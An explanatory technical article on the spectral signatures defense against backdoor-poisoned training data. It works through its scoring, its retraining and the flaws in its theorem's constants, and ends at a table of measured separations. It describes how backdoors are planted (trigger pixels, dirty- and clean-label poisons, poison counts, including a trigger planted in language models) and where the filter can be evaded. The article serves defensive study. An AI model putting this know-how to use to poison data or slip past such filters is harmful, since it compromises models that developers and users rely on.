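# The spectral signatures defense against backdoor-poisoned training data

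## Backdoored training data and the setting of the defense

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain pattern. An attacker can install one by planting examples in the training data, and the spectral signatures defense finds these examples. For each class, it finds the direction in which the network's internal representations vary most, then scores each example by its distance from the class average along that direction. It discards the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch.

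In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced the method for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. They borrowed its tools from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate quantities from data when someone may have corrupted part of it. Their concern was that networks need more training data than most developers can vet, so developers take it from outside sources, some of which may be hostile.

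The running example here is an attack on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs with ten classes, 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images in total. Suppose an attacker takes 500 pictures of cars, turns one pixel in the middle of each brown, labels them all "cat" and adds them to the training set. A developer then downloads the set and trains a classifier on it. The classifier does as well as any other on ordinary photographs, but it labels cars with the brown pixel as "cat". The pixel is the trigger, "cat" is the target class, and the 500 altered pictures are the poisoned examples, or poisons. Tran and colleagues used this attack with 250 or 500 poisons and remarked that the pixel could pass for dirt on the car.

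The network learns the rule because it helps fit the training labels. Nothing about the shape of a car supports the label "cat", and thousands of unmarked cars in the dataset are labeled "automobile", so only the brown pixel sets the 500 apart. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) observed this reliance on the trigger in a related attack by tracking the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on poisoned images. The loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high throughout training when they removed the trigger from the same images.

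### Early patch triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the first attack of this kind to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They began with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and marked images with either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the marked digits.

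Gu and colleagues then moved to photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each of the three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it on a stop sign near their office also worked. In one of the networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. This matters for the later defense because a network with such neurons represents triggered images differently from all other images.

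In *BadNets* the attacker trains the network, as a dishonest cloud provider might, and gives the victim the finished model. A defense that filters training data is little help there, because the victim never has the poisoned data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding only a few training examples, without knowing the victim's model or the rest of its training data. About 50 poisoned examples among some 600,000 gave a face recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and an ordinary pair of reading glasses could serve as the trigger.

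Even backdoors this simple work on small classifiers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates between 97% and 100% on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for every model and poison rate in its tests.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

The threat model of Tran and colleagues falls between those two. The attacker can access and alter the training data, and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. The defender trains the network on outside data that may be corrupt, and can therefore inspect every training example and internal activation, and train a second time. Tran and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker also knows about the filter and can design the poisons to evade it, which matters a good deal for how widely their results apply.

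The attacker wants the network to stay accurate on clean inputs, because otherwise the developer will notice and discard it, and to assign the target label to inputs with the trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call the first aim imperceptibility and the second effectiveness. NIST notes that the attacker must not only alter the training data but also be able to put the trigger on inputs once the network is in use.

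The car-to-cat attack is a dirty-label attack, because its poisons carry plainly wrong labels. This makes them vulnerable to a much cruder check than spectral signatures. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 dirty-label poisons, and sorted the images by loss. They found about 20 of the poisons among the 300 or so images with the highest loss, and a person inspecting those images could easily recognize that a car labeled "cat" is mislabeled.

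A clean-label attack avoids this by keeping labels that look correct. In the running example, the attacker would mark pictures of cats and leave them labeled "cat". Marking alone works poorly because the network can recognize the cats from their appearance, so training does little to make it rely on the pixel. When Turner and colleagues tried this on each CIFAR-10 class, only one class passed 50% attack success, even with a quarter of the class marked. They then made the marked images harder to recognize, either by blending each one slightly toward another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation that confuses classifiers. Both methods kept the pictures plausible to a human eye. With the perturbation, 75 poisoned images were enough to pass 50% success on half the classes. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones,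 but they are the more realistic threat when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, and antivirus software labels it.

### Representations as points in space

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function. Gu and colleagues write this as

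a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_i is the list of outputs, or activations, of layer i, the weights w_i and biases b_i come from training, and φ is the nonlinear function. For a given image, the activations at a chosen layer are the image's representation at that layer. The first layers of an image network typically respond to edges, while later ones respond to features closer to what the picture shows. Tran and colleagues work with a late layer, having found the trigger's signal too weak to detect in the raw pixels.

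If the layer has d neurons, a representation is a list of d numbers, and so a point in d-dimensional space. If d were 3, the 5,500 training images labeled "cat" could be pictured as dots in a room. The 5,000 real cats would form a cloud, somewhat longer in one direction than in the others, and the 500 marked cars would form a smaller clump off to one side.

One dot in eleven belongs to the clump, so the mean of all the dots lies one eleventh of the way from the center of the cat cloud to the center of the clump. Δ is the difference between those two centers, which are the mean representations of the clean and poisoned examples. Centering the representations means subtracting the overall mean from each, which makes their new mean zero.

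The covariance describes how the dots spread around the balance point. It is a d × d matrix Σ that holds the variance of each coordinate and, for each pair of coordinates, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. It also gives the variance along any other direction: for an arrow u of length one, that variance is uᵀΣu. The top singular vector v is the arrow for which this number is largest. In the room, it points along the longest axis of the whole arrangement, cloud and clump together. (The name comes from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, here the matrix whose rows are the centered representations. The same v is also the top eigenvector of the covariance.)

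The defense projects each example's representation onto the line through the mean along v, the direction of greatest variation. An example's outlier score is the squared distance from the mean to its projection. If the poisoned examples are numerous enough and far enough from the clean ones, v points toward them, and the marked cars score higher than the cats. If the poisoned examples are few or close to the clean ones, v follows ordinary differences among cats, such as pose or background, and the scores reveal little about which examples are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues use the term "latent separability" for the assumption that clean and poisoned examples of a class lie apart in the representation. The spectral signatures defense relies on a somewhat stronger assumption, that they are also separated along v.

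### How researchers measure attack and defense

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Turner and colleagues write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ],

where f is the trained network, T adds the trigger to an input x, and y is the true label. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a cat that the network calls a cat is no success for the attacker.

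Papers define this rate differently. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the backdoored network classified correctly before the trigger was added, which excludes ordinary mistakes. The threshold for a successful attack also varies. Tran and colleagues set it at roughly 90%, while *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) requires more than 50%. Zero is not always the right benchmark for a repaired network. In one of the 2018 attacks on the cat class, a network trained without poisoned data still classified 8% of the marked test images as cats, so a defense could be expected to lower the rate only to 8%.

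Two further measures of the filter itself are the number of poisoned examples it misses and the number of clean ones it removes. Suppose it removes 750 of the 5,500 images labeled "cat", and 490 of those are marked cars. It has then missed 10 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 260 of the 5,000 clean ones. Tran and colleagues report the number of poisoned examples left. Many later papers report rates instead, including *RPP* (2026), which still uses spectral signatures as a comparison method. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches, here 98%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 5.2%. Both matter because a handful of remaining poisoned examples may be enough to rebuild the backdoor in retraining, and removing clean images loses useful training data.

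### Two ways of counting poison

Poison rates are easy to misread when comparing papers, because some are percentages of the target class and others are percentages of the whole training set. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), which tests spectral signatures among other methods, uses rates of 10% to 30% of the target class. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) divides by the whole training set, as do Gu and colleagues. Turner and colleagues give class percentages in the main text and whole-dataset percentages in an appendix.

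On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images equal 10% of a 5,000-image class and 1% of the 50,000-image training set. Tran and colleagues add the poisoned images to the class instead of replacing clean ones, so the class grows to 5,500 images, of which 9.1% are poisoned.

| Poisons added | Against the original class of 5,000 | Share of the enlarged class (ε) | Against the training set of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
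| 250 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

As the last row shows, "10%" can be very misleading without saying what it is a percentage of. If it means 10% of the whole training set, there are as many images falsely labeled as cats as there are real cat images.

Here, ε always means the fraction of all target-class examples that are poisoned, shown in the third column of the table. Tran and colleagues use it for three different quantities. In their theorem it is this fraction, in their algorithm it is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and in their results it is the percentage of added images, shown in the second column.

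For a filter that works class by class, the poisoned fraction ε matters because it determines how much weight the poisoned examples have in the class's mean and covariance. The attack's success, however, can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their fraction. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In every model 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. These language models have no target class, so the result does not transfer directly to CIFAR-10. But if image classifiers behave similarly, adding clean examples to the target class helps the attacker, because the same few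 hundred poisons still work and have less weight in the statistics used to detect them.

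## How examples are scored, removed and the model retrained

The spectral signatures procedure trains a network twice. The first run uses all the data, including the poisoned examples, and the resulting network is used only to produce representations. The second run uses the data that remains after filtering and produces the network the developer deploys. Tran and colleagues give the steps in Algorithm 1 of their paper. The inputs are the training set, an untrained network with a layer chosen to provide the representations, and an upper bound, here called b, on the number of poisoned examples.

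### From representations to scores

After the first training run, the algorithm takes each class separately, so it compares images labeled "cat" only with one another. Let the class have n examples x_1, …, x_n, and let R(x_i) be the representation of x_i, a list of d numbers. The algorithm first computes the class mean,

R̂ = (R(x_1) + … + R(x_n)) / n,

then subtracts it from every representation and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M with n rows and d columns. For the cat class with its 500 marked cars, M has 5,500 rows.

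Subtracting the mean is essential because the top singular vector would otherwise mostly follow the long mean that the images share, which doesn't help tell them apart. In the two attacks for which Tran and colleagues give these figures, the mean representation of the clean class had a length of about 79 for birds and 89 for cats, and adding the poisons moved it by only about 6 and 7, respectively.

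The algorithm next finds v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the arrow of length one that makes

‖Mv‖² = vᵀMᵀMv

as large as possible, where MᵀM is n times the covariance matrix Σ. The outlier score of example i is then

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².

The product inside the outer parentheses is a signed distance from the mean along v. Squaring it removes the sign, which is arbitrary because if v is a top singular vector, so is −v, and software may return either. Without the square, the same poisons could rank at the top in one run and at the bottom in another. In *SPECTRE*, a later defense built on the same idea, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) write the 2018 score as an absolute value, which gives the same ranking.

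The outlier scores in a class sum to ‖Mv‖², so v is also the direction that maximizes the total. This is why a large group of poisoned examples far from the rest of the class can pull v toward it.

Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its projection onto a random direction. Length separated poisoned from clean examples somewhat, but with substantial overlap, and the random projection did not separate them well enough either. This is unsurprising, because length adds up variation along all d directions, most of which are unrelated to the trigger, and a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to point toward the poisoned examples.

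### A worked example

Suppose the layer has two neurons, so each representation is a point in the plane, and the class has ten examples. Eight are clean, two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The other two are poisoned, both at (0, 6), so ε is 0.2.

The horizontal coordinates cancel. The vertical ones add up to 12, which puts the mean at (0, 1.2), one fifth of the way from the center of the clean points to the poisons. After centering,

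MᵀM = [ 4  0 ; 0  61.6 ].

The two numbers on the diagonal are the sums of the squared horizontal and vertical distances from the mean. The vertical sum is far larger, so v is (0, 1). Without the poisons, both sums would be 4 and no direction would stand out.

| Point | Copies | After centering | Distance along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6), poison | 2 | (0, 4.8) | 4.8 | 23.04 |
| (0, −1) | 2 | (0, −2.2) | −2.2 | 4.84 |
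| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −1.2) | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | (−1, −1.2) | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | (0, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The scores sum to 61.6, and the two poisons account for about three quarters of that. If the defender correctly assumes two poisons, the algorithm removes 1.5 × 2 = 3 points. These are both poisons and one of the two clean points at (0, −1), which tie for the third-highest score.

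Squaring makes the scores independent of the sign of v. If the software had returned v = (0, −1) in this example, every distance in the fourth column would change sign, and the poisons, at −4.8, would have the lowest values in the class. A filter that removed the three largest unsquared values would then discard three clean points and keep both poisons. Squaring prevents this, but it also makes clean points on the far side of the mean from the poisons, such as the one at (0, −1), look suspicious.

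### Removal and retraining

The algorithm discards the 1.5b highest-scoring examples from each class. It combines the remaining examples into a new training set and trains the network on it from a new random initialization, because the first network's weights already contain the backdoor. The new network can learn the backdoor only from poisoned examples that the filter missed.

Tran and colleagues give no derivation for the factor of 1.5, which acts as a safety margin. With 500 poisons and a bound of exactly 500, the algorithm removes 750 examples from the target class, so it catches every poison as long as no more than 250 clean images score higher than the lowest-scoring poison. Hayase and colleagues kept the factor in SPECTRE and found that performance was not sensitive to it. However, SPECTRE rescales the representations before scoring them so that poisons stand out more, so the original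 method may be more sensitive to the factor.

The algorithm ranks examples by score and removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, without requiring scores to pass a threshold. It does not test whether an attack has taken place, so it removes as many examples from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one.

Filtering can make the backdoor worse if it removes clean examples and leaves the poisoned ones. If all 750 examples removed from the cat class were real cats, the 500 marked cars would rise from 9.1% of the class to 10.5%. Hayase and colleagues observed this effect in practice when there were few poisoned examples, and filtering sometimes left a network more susceptible to the trigger than no defense did.

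### What the defender must supply

The hardest input to obtain is the bound b. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), a study of attacks on code-completion models, explains that the defender does not need to know how the poisoning works but does have to guess how much of it there is. Researchers who test the method usually don't have to guess, because they planted the poisons themselves. Hayase and colleagues, for example, set the number of removals from the true count in all their experiments.

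The next table shows how different guesses would affect the running example, in which 500 poisoned images are added to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. It assumes that every poisoned image scores higher than every clean cat, so real results can be no better.

| Assumed bound b | Removed per class | Poisons left | Clean images lost, all ten classes filtered | Clean images lost, only "cat" filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
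| 100 | 150 | 350 | 1,350 | 0 |
| 250 | 375 | 125 | 3,375 | 0 |
| 500 | 750 | 0 | 7,000 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 14,500 | 1,000 |

If the guess is too low, some poisons remain however good the scores are, and 125 may be enough to rebuild some backdoors. A cautious defender would therefore guess high, within limits, and accept losing some clean data. If a dataset of 50,000 images had 100 classes instead of ten, each class would hold 500 images, and a bound of 500 would delete the entire dataset.

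Some later implementations remove a fixed percentage of examples, so they don't need a bound on the number of poisons. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) discards the top 15% of each class. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which documents a large comparison of attacks and defenses, also sets the cutoff at the 85th percentile. In a class of 5,000, 15% is 750 examples, the same number that Algorithm 1 removes for a bound of 500. The number removed scales with the size of the class, but choosing the percentage still means guessing how much of the class is poisoned. If the attacker adds 5,000 poisons to the cat class, bringing it to 10,000 images, a 15% filter removes 1,500 images and leaves at least 3,500 poisons.

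The defender must also choose which layer's output to use. Tran and colleagues used the output of the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the end of their network. Because the method needs this internal output, a developer who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers cannot use it.

Finally, the first network must have learned the backdoor. The defense relies on training to amplify the trigger's signal in the representation, and a network that ignores the trigger is unlikely to represent the poisons differently from clean examples. The number of poisons needed to install the backdoor depends on the network. When Tran and colleagues repeated their tests on VGG, an older type of image classifier, 250 poisons often failed to install it, so they reported results only for 500. Poisons too weak to leave a signature in the first network could still have some effect on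 the retrained one, because the outcome of training varies from run to run.

### The cost in clean data

Most of the clean images that Algorithm 1 discards come from classes the attacker did not poison. With a bound of 500, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, or 7,500 of the 50,500 in the poisoned set. At most 500 of these are poisons, so it discards at least 7,000 clean images, or at least 14% of the original data. Of those clean images, 6,750 come from the nine classes other than "cat".

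In a class with no poisoned images, the filter removes the images at the extremes of ordinary variation rather than a random sample. These may be the rare cases that a classifier most needs in its training data. A reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper had a related concern, which remained after reading their reply, that they had not tested whether the algorithm would mistake harmless outliers for poisoned examples.

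The 2018 experiments may not have removed this many clean images. Algorithm 1 loops over every label, as it must if the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. But Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who adapted the method to source code in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), write that the original evaluation "assumed knowledge of the backdoor *target*", which suggests that it filtered only one class. Tran and colleagues report how many poisoned images survived the filter but not how many clean images it removed. Their retrained networks scored between 92.2% and 93.0% on clean test images, compared with 92.67% for a network trained without poisoned data. Such a small difference is more consistent with losing a few hundred clean images than 7,000, but it is not conclusive.

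*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) tested the defense by removing 1.5 times the poison count from every class, which discarded between 17.8% and 25.4% of the clean data in one set of six attacks. SPECTRE removed that number of examples from only one class and lost at most 0.3% of the clean data, but it caught no poisons in five of the six attacks.

To filter only one class, a defender must first identify which class the attack targets. Hayase and colleagues run their own filter on each class, use the remaining examples to estimate the class's normal variation, rescale all its examples accordingly and compute their average outlier score. The class with the highest average is the suspected target. This method picked the right class in every attack they tried that had a success rate above 33%. The same step could in principle precede the original method,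 but it is not part of Algorithm 1.

### Computing cost

Another reviewer of the 2018 paper asked how much computation the singular value decomposition takes and whether the method could work at large scale. The decomposition requires less than training the model does. Wu and colleagues put the computation for the whole defense at d³, where d is the dimension of the representation, plus a complete training run.

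In Hayase and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which used the same type of network as Tran and colleagues, d is 4,096. For the cat class, M then holds about 22.5 million numbers, or 90 megabytes at four bytes each. Computing MᵀM takes roughly 92 billion multiplications, and finding its eigenvectors takes on the order of d³, or 69 billion. For all ten classes, the two steps take around 1.5 trillion in total.

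Training takes far more computation than the decomposition. Wu and colleagues' retraining runs on CIFAR-10 make 100 passes over the data, so the network processes about five million images. Divided among these images, the decomposition's multiplications come to roughly 300,000 per image. A single early layer of the network, with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels applied across a 32 × 32 image, needs about 2.4 million per image, and the network has some thirty layers.

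A defender can reduce the computation further, because the score needs only the top singular vector, v. The usual method, power iteration, starts with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by M and then Mᵀ, rescaling it to length one after each round. Each round stretches the vector most along v, so it gradually turns in that direction. In the worked example, one round takes (1, 1) to (4, 61.6) before rescaling, already nearly vertical. For the cat class, a round takes about 45 million multiplications. The method converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together.

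Most of the added computation therefore comes from the second training run, which roughly doubles the total needed to produce the model. This hardly matters for a small image classifier, but it could well decide whether anyone uses the defense on a model that takes weeks to train on rented hardware.

### Software

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library of attacks and defenses for machine learning, includes the method as the class SpectralSignatureDefense in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module. The user passes in a trained classifier and the training data, and gets back the outlier scores of the suspected poisons and a list that marks every example as clean or poisoned. The user then has to remove the suspects and retrain the model separately.

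The library's default expected share of poison is 0.33, and its default multiplier is 1.5. If the library combines them as Algorithm 1 does, it flags 49.5% of the examples, whatever the data contain. On CIFAR-10 that would be almost 25,000 images, so reproducing the 2018 setting would require lowering the expected share to about 0.1.

BackdoorBench, the benchmark used in Wu and colleagues' comparison, includes two versions of the defense. *defense.spectral* runs the full procedure, from reading a backdoored model's activations to retraining and measuring the attack success rate. It treats every class as a possible target, as Algorithm 1 does, unless the user names a target label. *detection_pretrain.spectral* stops after detection and records the true and false positive rates. Its user specifies the layer and the percentile above which an example counts as poisoned.

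## The theorem behind the score and what it requires

The outlier scores pick out the poisoned examples only if v, the direction of greatest variation in a class, points roughly from the clean examples toward the poisoned ones. A lemma by Tran and colleagues shows that this holds if the means of the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each group. The proof is short, and its central idea comes from robust statistics.

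### The idea from robust statistics

An attacker who corrupts a single number in a list can move the average arbitrarily far, and the usual remedy is to take the median instead. In high dimensions there is no such easy remedy. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why using points from a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in every direction. In d dimensions, a typical point lies about √d from the mean, which is 64 if d is 4,096. An attacker who controls 10% of the points can put them all 64 units out in the same direction. This moves the mean by 6.4, yet no planted point is unusually far from the center. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce an error of the same order, and the Tukey median, which resists such attacks, is intractable to compute in general.

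Two groups found efficient methods in 2016: Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. The first group's "crucial observation" was that a few corrupted points can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie far out in some particular direction. The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane puts numbers on this. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction, those points must lie on average δ/ε from the true mean along it. They therefore add at least

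ε (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction, measured around the true mean. In the example above this is 6.4²/0.1, or about 410, where the variance should be 1. The top eigenvector of the covariance reveals such a direction.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting filter, which finds a direction in which the data look wrong, finds a limit on how many points should lie far out along it, and removes the points that violate this limit. The filter repeats these steps until no direction has excessive variance. Algorithm 1 of the spectral signatures paper uses the same direction but makes one pass and removes a fixed number of points.

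The two methods also have different goals. A filter for estimating a mean needs to remove only the outliers that shift it, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that the rest may be impossible to distinguish from honest data. A backdoor defense cannot ignore poisons that barely shift the class mean, because they may still teach the network the trigger. Guarantees about estimated means therefore do not carry over directly, and Tran and colleagues needed a guarantee about the poisons themselves.

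### Spectral separability

Let D be the distribution of clean representations in the target class and W the distribution of poisoned ones. The whole class is the mixture F = (1−ε)D + εW, with mean μ_F, and v is the top eigenvector of its covariance. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t > 0 for which

Pr[ |(X − μ_F)·v| > t ] < ε when X comes from D, and

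Pr[ |(X − μ_F)·v| < t ] < ε when X comes from W.

In words, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold t, and less than a fraction ε of the poisons lie within it. In the ten-point example from the previous section, the clean points lie at most 2.2 from the mean along v and the poisons at 4.8, so any t between those values separates the two groups.

Tran and colleagues write that removing the ε-fraction of points with the largest projections then essentially guarantees the removal of every poison. The definition alone does not guarantee this. With the 5,000 cats and 500 marked cars, ε is 1/11, so up to 454 cats may lie beyond the threshold and up to 45 marked cars within it. If all 454 cats scored higher than any car, removing the top 500 images would catch only 46 of the poisons, and removing 750, as Algorithm 1 does, would catch 296. A defender would have to remove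 954 images to be sure of clearing everything beyond the threshold, and 45 poisons could still remain. This is the worst case the definition permits, and real data may be far from it.

The main result, Lemma 3.1, gives a condition for separability. Suppose that ε is below 1/2 and that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, which the paper writes as Σ_D, Σ_W ⪯ σ²I. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

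where Δ = μ_D − μ_W is the difference between the two means, then D and W are ε-spectrally separable.

In the ten-point example, the clean points have variance 0.5 in each direction and the two poisoned points coincide, so σ² is 0.5. With ε at 0.2, the lemma requires the squared distance between the centers to be at least 15, and it is 36. For the marked cars, the centers must be at least about 8.1σ apart. The dimension d does not appear in the requirement because σ² bounds the variance in any single direction, not the total variance.

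### Why the top singular vector finds the poisons

The first step of the proof splits the covariance of the mixture into parts. Measured from the overall mean, the clean center is at εΔ and the poisoned center at −(1−ε)Δ. Each group's spread around the overall mean is its own covariance plus a term for the offset of its center. Weighting the groups by their shares gives

Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

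The last term is the variance due to the gap between the two centers. Along a unit vector u, it contributes ε(1−ε)(u·Δ)². In the ten-point example, the clean points contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the vertical variance, the poisons' own spread contributes nothing, and the gap contributes 0.16 × 36 = 5.76. The total is 6.16, one tenth of the 61.6 found earlier by adding up squared distances.

Next, compare v with the direction of Δ. Along Δ the mixture has variance of at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², and v has the largest variance of any direction, so its variance is at least as great. On the other hand, the two groups' own spread can contribute no more than σ² along v. Putting these together,

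ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)²,

and therefore

(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is below 1/2, the subtracted term is at most a third of ‖Δ‖². Projecting onto v then preserves at least two thirds of the squared distance between the centers, so v is within about 35 degrees of the line through them. This is Lemma 3.3 in the paper.

The last step, Lemma 3.2, uses the distance between the centers to show that individual points are separated. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. Setting k = 1/√ε makes that fraction ε. So, along v, all but a fraction ε of the clean examples lie within σ/√ε of the clean center, and all but a fraction ε of the poisons lie within the same distance of theirs.

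Write s for |v·Δ|, the distance between the two centers along v. The clean center is εs from the overall mean and the poisoned center is (1−ε)s from it on the other side. A threshold that suits both groups exists if the second distance exceeds the first by at least two margins of σ/√ε:

(1−2ε)s ≥ 2σ/√ε.

Chebyshev's inequality is very conservative because it holds for every distribution with a finite variance. If both groups were bell-shaped and only just met this last requirement at ε = 1/11, about two of the 5,000 cats would lie beyond the threshold, while the definition allows 454.

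### Checking the constants

The paper prints a few of these steps incorrectly. Lemma 3.3 states that (v·Δ)² ≥ 2σ²/ε, but its proof gives two thirds of 6σ²/ε, which is 4σ²/ε. The larger figure is necessary because of Lemma 3.2, which says that if s exceeds ασ/√ε, the share of poisons on the wrong side of the threshold is below ε/(α−1)². Using 4σ²/ε makes α equal to 2 and gives the bound of ε that the definition requires, while using 2σ²/ε makes α equal to √2 and raises the bound to about 5.8ε.

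Lemma 3.2 has problems of its own. Its statement measures distances from each group's own mean, while its proof measures them from the overall mean, as the definition does. The proof also treats the difference between the two centers' distances from the overall mean as s, when it is (1−2ε)s. With the missing factor restored, s² must be at least 4σ²/(ε(1−2ε)²). Combining this with the bound on (v·Δ)² above, the argument goes through if

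‖Δ‖² ≥ (σ²/ε) × [ 4/(1−2ε)² + 1/(1−ε) ].

The bracket takes the place of the constant 6.

| ε | Constant the argument needs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 |
| 4.8% (250 poisons added to 5,000 images) | 5.9 |
| 5% | 6.0 |
| 9.1% (500 poisons added to 5,000 images) | 7.1 |
| 10% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 12.4 |
| 40% | 101.7 |

The correction is small at the poison rates in the 2018 experiments, and the lemma still requires the squared distance between the means to be several times σ²/ε. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and say they did not try to optimize them.

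The printed lemma is false, though, when ε is closer to one half. Let ε be 0.4 and put all the points on a line. Half the clean points lie one unit above the clean mean and half one unit below, and the poisons do the same around their own mean. Then σ² is 1, and the lemma requires the means to be at least √15, or 3.87, apart. At that distance, the clean points lie 0.55 and 2.55 from the overall mean, and the poisons lie 1.32 and 3.32 from it. No threshold puts more than 60% of the clean points inside and more than 60% of the poisons outside. As the two groups approach equal size, their centers become equally far from the overall mean, and distance from it no longer helps tell them apart. The lemma does not cover an attacker who adds 5,000 poisons to a class of 5,000.

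### From distributions to a training set

Lemma 3.1 concerns idealized distributions, while a defender has a finite set of images. An appendix to the paper therefore gives a version for n random draws from the mixture. It requires ε below 1/4 and a squared distance of at least 10σ²/ε. It also assumes that no representation lies more than a fixed multiple of the typical distance from its group's mean. If n is at least of the order of

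(d log n)/ε,

the draws are spectrally separable with probability of at least 9/10. The proof first shows that the covariance measured in each group is unlikely to exceed 5σ²/4 in any direction, then applies Lemma 3.1 to the sample. The version therefore inherits the missing factor: near ε = 1/4 the argument needs a constant of at least 17, not 10.

CIFAR-10 is far too small to meet this sample size requirement. With d = 4,096, as in the later experiments by Hayase and colleagues, and 5,500 images in the class, (d log n)/ε is about 388,000 before any constant factor. The bound used in the proof requires at least 16 d log d examples in each group, which would mean about 545,000 images of marked cars.

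Lemma 3.1 does not require random draws. It applies to the training set itself if D places equal weight on each clean image in the class and W places equal weight on each poisoned one. Someone who knows which examples are poisoned can then measure the means and covariances and check the condition directly. Sample size matters only for inferring those quantities from assumptions about where the images came from.

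### The condition on measured representations

Tran and colleagues did not make this check, but they published enough numbers to make it for two attacks. One attack labels marked images of cars as cats, and the other labels marked images of planes as birds. For each attack, they report how far the poisons moved the class mean, and they list the three largest singular values with and without the poisons.

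The calculation assumes that each attack used 500 poisons, so that ε is 1/11, and that the figures with and without poisons come from the same trained network. The first assumption fits the remark by Tran and colleagues that 250 poisons were too few to install these two backdoors. Under these assumptions, the shift in the mean is ε‖Δ‖, so multiplying it by 11 gives the distance between the two centers. The squared top singular value of the clean class, divided by 5,000, is the largest variance among clean images. The value of σ² is at least this large, and it is larger if the poisons vary more.

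| | Cats plus marked cars | Birds plus marked planes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the class mean (published) | 7.343 | 6.194 |
| Top singular value, clean images only (published) | 1,016.9 | 1,194.2 |
| Top singular value with poisons (published) | 1,883.9 | 1,613.5 |
| Squared distance between the centers, ‖Δ‖² | about 6,500 | about 4,600 |
| Largest clean variance, σ² | about 207 | about 285 |
| Squared distance the lemma requires, 6σ²/ε | about 13,650 | about 18,800 |

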